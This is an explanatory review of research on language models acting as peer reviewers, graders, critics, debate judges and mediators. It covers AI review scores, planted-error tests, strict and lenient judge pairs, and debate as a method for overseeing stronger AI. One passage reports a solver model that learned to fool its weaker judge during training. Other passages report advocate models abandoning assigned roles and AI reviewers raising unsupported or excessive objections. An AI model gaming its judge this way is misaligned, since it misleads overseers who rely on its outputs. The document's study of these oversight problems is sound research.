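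The low ratings for orals are weaker evidence of harshness than they seem. ICLR selected those papers partly because their reviewers had rated them highly, and some of those reviewers were probably more generous than average. A second human panel would probably have rated the same papers lower too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Rounding also contributes to the low ratings, because a model whose assessment exactly matched a human average of 6.5 would have had to give a 6 or an 8.

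Alharbi's study grouped papers by their human scores, and this selection would also pull a second set of ratings towards the middle. But it can't explain why papers that people had clearly rejected averaged 7 or more.

The models may also have read better versions of some papers than the human reviewers did. Alharbi points out that the public file of an accepted ICLR paper is the final version, revised after review, while that of a rejected paper is the version the reviewers read. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez removed signs of the decision from their files, but any revisions would have remained and could have helped the models tell accepted papers from rejected ones. Fichtl and colleagues saved the submissions before revised versions appeared, and GPT-5 still rated the accepted papers 0.87 points higher than the rejected ones.

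None of the three studies compared the same model with and without the reviewer's role. They show that asking a model for a conference review isn't enough to produce low scores, but the models might have given even higher scores without the role.

### What experts thought of the criticism

A score doesn't show whether the criticisms behind it are sound. Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three models, which could open the papers' code and search the web. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and, for those that were at least marginally significant, decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

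| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models made more mistaken criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more significant on average. This makes it unlikely that the models were fixating on trivial flaws.

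The instructions may have helped the models, though. Kim and colleagues allowed them at most five criticisms per paper, and they averaged 4.2. Human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues consider the cap a stricter test for the models, but it also gives a reviewer a reason to leave out small points.

Their later benchmark, which uses AI judges in place of the scientists, suggests that the effect of limiting the number of criticisms depends on the system. With a limit of five, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 4.7 criticisms per paper, and 71% of them met all three standards. A different reviewing program that used the same model without a limit wrote 18.6 per paper, and 58% met all three. The longer lists covered only slightly more of the good points that people had raised, 41% compared with 39%. But when Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five to fifteen, it wrote about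 twice as many criticisms and their quality did not fall.

The complaint that the models criticize too much comes mainly from the scientists' written comments. Of 260 comments about the models' weaknesses, 54 were about ignorance of a field's norms, 46 about demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope, and 37 about claims that something was missing when the paper contained it. The comments were optional, so they show what bothered the scientists but not how often these problems occurred.

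In one case, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the detail was absent but dismissed the objection, because the laboratory, CERN, keeps such material internally and the field doesn't expect authors to release it. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a study of air pollution hadn't corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues say this type of error occurs because the system summarises files that exceed the models' limited working space, and the summaries lose details.

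A model can make either mistake without being inclined to find fault. A model assigned the role of reviewer could avoid both if it knew the field's customs and took the whole paper into account. The comments about harsh or excessive demands are closer to the stereotype of a fault-finding reviewer, but opinions differ on what counts as minor. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time and on its significance only 60% of the time.

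Agreement among AI reviewers is weaker confirmation than agreement among people, because models that raise the same objection may only share a tendency to raise it. About 21% of the pairs of criticisms from two different models made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two people. Still, about a quarter of the models' criticisms matched none from the human reviewers, and the scientists judged 82% of these unmatched criticisms correct.

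### Longer lists and different priorities

AI reviewers write long reviews when no limit is set. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged about 3,400 words, compared with 450 for human reviews. The median number of concerns was 36 in GPT-5's reviews and 11 in human ones. GPT-5 proposed an action for every weakness, whereas people did so for 69% of theirs. The models' requests were also more often for new experiments or analyses, while people's were more often for clarifications or changes to the text. An author who took every request seriously would therefore have far more work after an AI review.

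GPT-5 seemed thorough mostly because its reviews were long. Its full reviews covered about 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while a single human review covered 27% of those raised by the other human reviewers. When Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of concerns, GPT-5 did about as well as a person. It covered 46% of the human concerns classed as essential and 12% of those classed as minor. This is evidence that it didn't look only for trivial problems, but it doesn't show how many of its own 36 concerns were trivial.

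*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compares human reviews of 11,560 submissions to ICLR 2025 with reviews of the same papers by Gemma3-27B. The researchers split both sets of reviews into separate weaknesses and questions. About 45% of the weaknesses people raised concerned a paper's ideas, contribution or place in its field, compared with 38% of Gemma's. The weaknesses Gemma raised more often concerned procedure, but it also more often explained why a weakness mattered. Gemma asked more about causes and mechanisms, while people's questions more often pointed to a specific revision.

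Yang and colleagues then gave Gemma an "expert" prompt for 600 of the papers. The prompt kept the output format but put more emphasis on a paper's importance, robustness, and whether the evidence supported its claims. The share of weaknesses about larger scientific issues rose from 37.7% to 40.6%, slightly closer to human reviewers' 44.6%. The depth of argument, scored from 1 to 5, rose from 1.77 to 2.96, far above human reviewers' 1.58. The share of questions that guided a revision fell from 36% to 31%, further from human reviewers' 44%.

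Gemma seems to have raised fewer objections under the expert prompt and argued each at greater length. Dividing Yang and colleagues' totals by the number of reviews gives about 13.5 weaknesses per review under the ordinary prompt, 7.6 under the expert prompt and 6.9 for human reviewers. The comparison is rough because the ordinary figure covers all the papers and the expert figure only 600 of them. The expert prompt also described what an expert cares about, so the change reflects those instructions and not just the word "expert".

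The size of the change in argument is uncertain because Gemma also classified the criticisms, and a human check agreed with it only 65% of the time on whether a weakness came with proper reasoning. Agreement was 89% for a second model, Qwen3-32B, and most of the differences between people's reviews and those from the ordinary prompt remained when Yang and colleagues switched to it.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

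The AAAI-26 conference tested an AI review system built on GPT-5 with real submissions. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, then drafted a review, checked it for unsupported claims and revised it. Biswas and colleagues report that it reviewed every paper in less than a day, for under a dollar each. Such official use is still rare. Fichtl and colleagues surveyed the policies of 63 conferences on AI and related fields in May 2026 and found that only AAAI was running an AI review system, while 13 banned reviewers from using AI at all.

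Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one human or AI review. They rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews on identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher on thoroughness. They were rated worse on overemphasising minor issues, by 0.38 points, and on making technical errors, by 0.22 points. In written comments, people complained most often about poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance, and also about nitpicking and excessive length.

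These answers, about a different system in a different field, support the scientists' complaints in Kim and colleagues' study. But they are opinions from people who chose to respond and knew which reviews came from AI, so anyone who expected a machine to be pedantic might have noticed pedantry more. The AI had been told to write a factual, objective review, so the nitpicking didn't come from an explicit instruction to be harsh.

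About 49% of reviewers and chairs also agreed that the AI review had missed points a person would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed. But 47% agreed that it had found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

### Planted errors

To measure what a reviewer misses, researchers can insert an error into a paper and see whether the review mentions it. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 papers, each with one logical error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The paper's own system, a small model trained to keep a log of claims and evidence as it reads, found 27% of the errors. Six other systems found between 2% and 21%. With so few papers, the lead over the next best system is about seven errors.

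ProReviewer failed partly because it overlooked inconsistent numbers and confused cause with effect. In other cases it recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review, which a reviewer biased toward finding fault would be unlikely to do.

Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers, for example by changing a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place and leaving the original number elsewhere. The two models tested found 12.1% of the errors under an ordinary prompt, and 22.2% when also instructed to compare the abstract with the results, and the text with the figures and tables. The added instruction specified what to check, not how severe to be, so the improvement may have come from more careful reading.

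About half of the reviews that models wrote from text alone described figures the models had never received. Providing the figures didn't help, because the models then found fewer errors and gave higher scores.

The AAAI-26 system scored higher on its own test. Biswas and colleagues made 783 alterations to 120 published papers, and the full system detected 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. These results aren't comparable with the 27%, because the models and errors were different, some alterations affected a paper's story or presentation, and the AAAI system could run code and search the web. But it too left some of the errors it detected out of the final review. The stage that assessed significance detected 53% of the alterations to a paper's significance, while the final reviews mentioned only 45%.

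All three tests report hit rates without the corresponding false-alarm rates for unaltered papers, so they can't show whether a reviewer is better at detecting errors or just more critical. A review that lists 36 concerns also has more chances to mention the planted error than one that lists five.

### Generous scores, many objections and missed errors

These results are compatible because a review involves several decisions. A model may need very little evidence to write an objection but a great deal to recommend rejection. Finding a planted error is a separate task because it requires comparing particular statements in the paper.

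Suppose a paper's abstract claims a speed-up of 2.5 times, but its results show 2.25. A model could praise the speed-up, ask for more datasets and another baseline (an existing method to compare against), and give the paper a 7. The review would be both generous and critical, and still get the speed-up wrong. Both requests would suit almost any machine-learning paper, and the model could make them without checking any numbers.

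Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers make much the same requests of every paper. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that models complained about missing baseline comparisons more often than people did, while people more often raised the cost of computation. Requests that barely change from paper to paper lengthen a review but do little to show which papers are worse, so there is little reason for them to affect the score. Llama 4 Scout's reviews covered 22% of the essential concerns that people raised, yet it rated accepted and rejected papers almost identically.

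AI reviewers can also give scores close to human ones without finding more errors. Fang and colleagues measured how close each system's ratings were to the human average, with 1 as a perfect match. CycleReviewer and DeepReview, two systems trained on past reviews, scored 0.84 and 0.85 but found only 2% and 5% of the planted errors. AI-Scientist-v2, running on a much larger model, scored 0.83 and found 21%. A system can match human ratings closely by learning what scores papers usually receive, without detecting the errors in a particular paper.

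Making an AI reviewer stricter overall could therefore fix its scores but make its criticism worse. For this reason, *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats missed weaknesses and unsupported objections as separate errors.

### Forms that require a weakness

The number of objections may depend on the required review format as much as on the role. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's prompt told the model to take the role of an ICLR reviewer, but its output format also called for "one or more weaknesses", so a model that found nothing wrong could not have followed it. The AAAI-26 format required weaknesses too. Fang and colleagues required them in training, where one of the four checks for a complete review was that it contained at least one weakness. All three also required strengths, so they didn't push only towards criticism, but the presence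 of objections in their reviews is not enough to show that a reviewer was harsh.

AI reviewers may still criticize a paper when the review form sets no minimum number of criticisms. Kim and colleagues asked for up to five, and every AI review contained at least two. The manuscripts had not yet been reviewed and probably did have room for improvement, and the models were still prompted to give criticisms.

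An experiment could separate the effect of the role from that of the review form by varying both the role title and whether the form requires a weakness or accepts "none". If the title mattered, it would increase unsupported objections even when the form accepted "none". None of these studies made that comparison.

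## Panels and debates with opposing roles

A developer who thinks a critic is too harsh can add a second model with the opposite role. If a strict judge takes half a point off every essay and a lenient judge adds half a point, their average is the score a neutral judge would have given. In general, if the strict judge subtracts s and the lenient judge adds l,

average score = neutral score + (l − s) ÷ 2

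The average is right only if s and l are equal. If the judges confer before settling on their scores, they must also move toward each other by equal amounts.

Opposed roles could also help by bringing out evidence. Someone arguing against a position looks for facts that its defender left out, so a judge that reads both sides may learn more than it would from either one. The judge has to tell which side has the better evidence, but the two sides don't have to be equally biased.

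### A strict judge and a lenient judge

Song and colleagues, whose strict prompt lowered essay scores without changing how well models ranked the essays, also tested whether opposite biases cancel out. The same six models scored the 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries, again from 1 to 5. In the main condition, one copy of a model had a strict prompt and another had a lenient one. Each copy first scored the text alone. Over the next four rounds, each read the other's scores and reasons and kept or revised its own scores. The researchers then averaged the two copies' final scores.

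The comparison conditions included a pair of judges with identical neutral prompts, and a pair with one strict and one lenient judge who saw each other's reasons with all numbers removed. The table gives averages over the six models.

| | Essays: mean score | Essays: RMSE | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
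| Human raters | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 | – | – |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.582 | 0.478 | 4.23 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Strict and lenient pair | 2.90 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Neutral pair | 3.25 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.96 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient pair, scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.040 | 0.399 | 3.67 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

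Pairing a strict judge with a lenient one did not cancel their biases. On essays, the midpoint of the two judges' separate averages was 0.334 below the human average, but the pair's average was 0.589 below it. On summaries, the midpoint was 0.335 below and the pair's average 0.454 below. The pair's essay average was only about a fifth of the way from the strict judge's average to the lenient judge's.

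Song and colleagues also conclude that the lenient prompt had only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect. They reach this figure by measuring both judges against the human average, which the lenient judge missed by 0.086 on essays and the strict judge by 0.754. But the single judge already scored essays 0.14 below the human average and summaries 0.35 below. Some of the strict judge's distance from the human raters was therefore there before anyone told it to be strict, while the lenient judge had to make up that distance before it could rise above them. Measuring from the single judge gives a different picture:

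| Change from the single judge | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient prompt | +0.23 | +0.29 |
| Strict prompt | −0.61 | −0.26 |

On this measure, the lenient prompt had more than a third of the strict prompt's effect on essays, and a slightly larger effect on summaries. The summary figures are less certain because the single judge's prompt for that task asked for a "strict and consistent" evaluator. If that wording lowered its scores, the table understates the strict prompt's effect and overstates the lenient one's. The neutral pair's average on summaries was almost the same as the single judge's, which suggests the wording made little difference, although the neutral judges had also conferred, which may have affected their scores.

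The pair still ended below the midpoint after the recalculation, because a new reference point moves the pair's result and the midpoint by the same amount. The strict judge did prevail in the discussion.

The instructions probably helped the strict essay judge. It had to assume that the essay had flaws and give no more than 3 for any criterion without specific evidence, while the lenient judge had to give at least 3 unless there were obvious flaws. Since the single judge's average was already above 3, a ceiling of 3 would change more scores than a floor of 3. In the discussion, the strict judge "may raise" scores it had set too low, but the lenient judge had to lower scores it had given without evidence. On summaries, where the two orders were about equally firm, the pair ended 0.12 below the midpoint instead of 0.25, though this is only a hint because the tasks differ in other ways. A flaw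 may also be easier to point to than the absence of one, which would favour the strict side in any discussion that demands evidence.

The prompts explicitly told the models which stance to take, so the experiment shows how one stance instruction can outweigh another. It doesn't test what the models would have done if given only the role titles.

Results also varied greatly between models. GPT-4o-mini's pair gave essays an average of 3.08 before the discussion and 2.45 after it, while Gemma-3-27B's pair stayed near 3.5 and was as accurate as a single judge. Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. The two copies of Qwen3.5-9B started a full point apart and nearly agreed after one round, but on a score that was far too low. Giving the roles to different models didn't solve the problem either, and the error depended on which model was strict. The RMSE on essays was 0.746 with Gemma-3-27B as the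 strict judge and Qwen3.5-9B as the lenient one, and 1.143 with the roles reversed.

Song and colleagues blame the opposed roles more than the discussion. This seems right for the average score, which stayed within 0.1 of the single judge's when the pair was neutral. But on essays, rank correlation fell from 0.504 with a single judge to 0.451 with the neutral pair and 0.424 with the opposed pair, so most of the drop occurred even without opposed roles.

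A developer could let the opposed models argue but not score. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), an advocate describes an essay's strengths and a skeptic describes its weaknesses, but neither may give a score, so their severity can't directly affect the average score. But the skeptic reads the advocate's argument before replying, an advantage the advocate lacks, so this design isn't even-handed either.

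### Advocates that abandon their role

Opposed roles can't balance each other if one of the models doesn't follow its assigned role. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) examined this problem in TRUST, a system that rates political statements by combining a critical, a balanced and a charitable advocate. Each advocate assessed 30 English statements five times, and another model classified the stance of each text. The critical advocate's texts matched its role 80% of the time and the balanced advocate's 89%, but the charitable advocate's matched only 10%. Dietrich's figures for how far the texts departed from their assigned roles imply that nearly half of the charitable advocate's texts were classified as critical.

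The charitable advocate's prompt told it to give statements the benefit of the doubt, but also to always put fact-check results ahead of its role. When Dietrich asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, in this role, to look for a valid core even in statements that the fact check contradicted, it stayed charitable about 40% of the time. It did so in all 44 cases where it rated the statement's factual argument positively and in none of the 71 where it rated the argument negatively. Dietrich takes this as evidence that facts override roles. However, Claude produced both the ratings and the texts, so they could be expected to agree.

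Different models also played the three roles, so the gap between 80% and 10% isn't purely an effect of the role. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the critical advocate, also sometimes dropped its role. In two of five runs it endorsed the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, a claim that Dietrich notes has support in mainstream economics.

This may reassure anyone who wants verdicts to follow the evidence, because the models often refused to defend claims that the evidence contradicted. It causes harm when a system averages the three assessments as if each advocate had kept to its assigned role. If the charitable advocate has written a second critical assessment, the average is biased towards criticism.

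### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Groups of people have long used a similar device, the devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the argument. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement, and she describes the experiment in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two others also preferred a low amount. A third person either agreed or argued for a high amount. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter made the same arguments, word for word, in both situations. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

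Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison the devil's advocate mainly led people to reinforce their original view. Their own experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. A sincere dissenter did better than a devil's advocate, whether the advocate was known to believe what they argued, known not to believe it, or had an unknown opinion. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking in a way that a role-player can't.

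Role-played dissent may still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups working on a planning problem. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer than groups using dialectical inquiry, in which people develop opposing plans and debate them. Both methods assign the disagreement, so the study can't show how either compares with a sincere dissenter.

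Language models have at least one advantage over human devil's advocates, which is that they can argue fluently for almost any position. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites evidence that people struggle to argue for things they don't believe and may produce weak objections as a result. It also describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model challenged groups making risk predictions and improved their decisions under some conditions. But a model's fluency also makes its objections harder to dismiss when they are wrong.

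The words in Nemeth's experiment were identical, so the difference came from what the listeners knew about the speaker. An LLM judge could respond the same way if its prompt reveals that an opponent's position is assigned. Song and colleagues' prompts revealed this by calling the other judge strict or lenient. To test this, an experimenter could give a judge the same objection twice, once described as an assigned argument and once as another model's own conclusion.

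### Debates with assigned sides

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or weaker model decides which one is right. Their proposal relies on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. The debaters' roles are deliberately one-sided, and the judge is supposed to benefit from hearing them challenge each other.

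In early studies, debate helped most when the judge couldn't see the evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a passage hidden from the judge. Debate improved accuracy, which reached up to 88% for non-expert human judges. The advantage was smaller when the judge could read the passage, so part of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting useful evidence. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested weaker judges on tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and coding, and found smaller and less consistent gains.

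Studies of AI debate often compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. This baseline can make debate look better than it is, because an adviser that must defend a wrong answer gives worse advice than one that can choose which answer to defend.

An opponent can prevent the loss of accuracy that a single adviser may cause. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o that worked from reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

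A single adviser assigned to argue a position often persuaded judges, even when the position was wrong. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the adviser argued for the right one, while those who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges could distinguish good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but not well enough to be safe with one advocate. Among judges with mainstream views, a right answer became a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of sessions with a debate.

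*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar questions, about scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns, one assigned to defend a true statement and the other a false one. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and barely changed after a consultancy. However, only about 90 people judged these debates, and they started below chance, which left more room to improve.

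Model judges had mixed results with debates on the same questions:

| Judge, with no assigned belief | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. These judges could already answer many of the questions correctly before the debate. A debate with assigned sides gives the false answer as much space as the true one, so a judge that starts out right 85% of the time has to weigh arguments well just to stay at 85%. Gemma apparently weighed them poorly, since its accuracy fell to about chance after the debate.

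Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges confer after the debate. In each panel of three or seven, they told some judges to believe the truth about the general topic and the others to believe something false, with one side larger by one judge. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop occurred in panels with a well-informed majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Panels did better when they voted without discussion than when they had to reach a consensus.

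Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. But Carro and colleagues also gave these judges demographic personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models.

Discussion can also lose the evidence it is supposed to bring out. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked important facts as models discussed ethical questions and the news. Up to 72% of those facts disappeared, while the models' positions grew closer.

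### Judges with personas

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges personas with the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges.

It isn't clear why the personas helped. If the models had been imitating the participants closely, they should have agreed with them more often, but after debates, judges with personas agreed with the corresponding people 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for judges without them. Rahman and colleagues report overall accuracy but not separate error rates for true and false claims, so the personas may have made the judges better at telling true claims from false ones or just more inclined toward one of the two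 answers. The experiment also had no control condition with an irrelevant persona.

An assigned belief can do far more harm when it bears directly on the question. Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a debate judge, to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. With the false belief, it answered 13.1% of the specific questions correctly before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. With the true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. The debate seems to have strengthened the belief Claude was assigned, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

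The prompts in both studies describe a person's background or beliefs, so neither result shows how a model behaves when given only a title such as "judge".

### What an advocate leaves out

A judge who reads only the two sides' accounts depends on what each side chooses to include. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Each model wrote summaries with no assigned role, as a judge, and as a lawyer for each side (a prosecutor and a defence attorney in criminal cases).

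Summaries written as a defence attorney included fewer of the facts than those written as a judge or with no role, even though the defence summaries by OpenAI's o1 model averaged 670 words, twice as many as its summaries with no role. In private-law cases, legally trained readers found that the summaries written as a lawyer for either side included fewer facts than the neutral ones. A judge who reads both sides' summaries may therefore still miss facts that both left out.

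It is less clear whether the remaining facts favoured the client. Cho and colleagues used language models to label each fact in the original decision as favourable or unfavourable to the defence. They then took the share of favourable facts that a summary included and subtracted the share of unfavourable facts it included. They did the same for the court's reasoning. A positive number means the summary leans towards the defence.

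| Criminal cases | Facts (GPT-4o) | Facts (DeepSeek) | Reasoning (GPT-4o) | Reasoning (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | +0.047 | +0.048 | −0.044 | −0.061 |
| Judge | +0.026 | +0.030 | −0.071 | −0.097 |
| Prosecutor | +0.001 | +0.019 | −0.093 | −0.105 |
| Defence attorney | +0.012 | +0.041 | −0.025 | −0.036 |

In their choice of facts, the summaries written with no assigned role favoured the defence more than the defence attorney's summaries did. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs of the analysis, so the table is weak evidence of any slant there. In their reasoning, the defence attorney's summaries favoured the defence most and the prosecutor's least, as expected.

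Human readers saw a much stronger slant. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of five criminal cases and judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but less than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries. Perhaps the slant lies mostly in how the summaries present the facts. The defence attorney's instructions were to begin with arguments for the client and then rebut likely objections, whereas the prosecutor's were to consider evidence on both sides. The results therefore reflect those instructions at least as much as the roles' names.

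### Critics that are free to agree

A developer can let the critic decide whether to object instead of assigning it a side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed and defended an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the baseline, the judge saw only the first model's output.

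The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. Judges in those pairings accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before, so they seem to have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just stricter. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, tended to reject too many correct answers without a debate. The critic's largest effect on this judge was to make it accept more correct answers, which an instruction to find fault would be unlikely to do.

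Critics made no measurable difference in the other two pairings. They were no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, so they had little to add. The judges also checked less for themselves when they had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16 to 31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited also had the most capable models.

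When a critic was useful, its first statement provided nearly all of the benefit, and judges gave the same verdict with or without the later rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases. These results, like those from the hidden-passage debates, suggest that an opponent is most useful when it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge can check it. A model assigned to object contributes little beyond more objections when the judge already has the evidence and can't weigh the arguments.

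Training can make even a useful critic too harsh. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematical problems and, in a separate role, to criticise its own solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in favour of its solution, and the critic's was the remaining share. The critic therefore received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

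In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Penalising critiques longer than a set limit of up to 150 words prevented this. The solver then reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy also did not decline as training continued, whereas the solver without a critic got worse as it learned to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic limited to 150 words may not have room to explain a real error clearly.

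## Mediators, area chairs and arbitrators

A mediator helps people reach an agreement, so proposing a compromise is part of the job. An arbitrator decides the matter for them, so an arbitrator who compromises when the evidence favours one side has made a mistake.

Mediators and arbitrators may need to answer the same dispute differently. In a case from *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), someone asked an acquaintance to delete a picture of them from social media, and the acquaintance refused and made fun of them. A person acting as mediator replied that the acquaintance had to delete the picture, because keeping it without consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested posting a different picture that both of them found funny. An evaluator who didn't know which message came from the model preferred GPT-4o's. But if the human mediator was right about the law, an arbitrator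 who gave GPT-4o's answer would have failed to decide the case.

### AI mediators

Tan and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes and collected messages from GPT-4o and from people with no mediation experience. Evaluators rated the model's message at least as good as the human one in 84% of the disputes. They often marked people down for proposing very specific solutions or saying who was at fault. A model can therefore earn a high rating as a mediator by not saying who was at fault, which an arbitrator has to decide.

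In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, human sellers argued with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Each dispute had a GPT-5 mediator, a crowd worker as mediator, or no mediator. Mediators could send a message after each turn. GPT-5 used 38% of these opportunities to suggest a trade-off, compared with 7% for the crowd workers.

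A mediator that splits the difference on each issue can miss a trade-off that is better for both sides. The buyer divided 100 points among its goals, giving 57 to a full refund and 14 to keeping its bad review online. Suppose the seller gives 60 points to getting that review removed and 20 to avoiding a refund. If the seller refunds everything and the buyer removes the review, the buyer gets 57 points and the seller gets 60. If they split the refund and leave the review up, the buyer gets 42.5 and the seller gets 10.

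GPT-5's prompt told it to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, so its behaviour doesn't show that the title "mediator" had any effect. The parties walked away without settling in 47% of disputes with GPT-5 as mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with none, but with only 164 disputes these differences could easily be chance. The sellers expressed less negative emotion after GPT-5's messages.

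In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, which used real Chinese civil disputes, legal experts compared simulated mediations with human ones. They preferred the model's preliminary solution in 10 of 20 disputes and the human one in 2. On awareness of fairness, they preferred the human mediator in 5 disputes and the model in 2. Most of the fairness comparisons were ties, and 20 disputes are too few to say much about either result.

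### Human arbitrators and the midpoint

Labour economists were studying whether arbitrators split the difference decades before language models could arbitrate. Arbitrators settle many pay disputes, especially in public services where a strike would be too disruptive. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can award any pay rise. Critics argued that arbitrators tend to choose the midpoint between the union's demand and the employer's offer. If so, each side has a reason to hold an extreme position, and bargaining stalls.

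Arbitrators have reasons to compromise. Compromising is easier than weighing the facts, and both sides usually have some say in who gets the next case, so an arbitrator who wants more work has to avoid upsetting either side.

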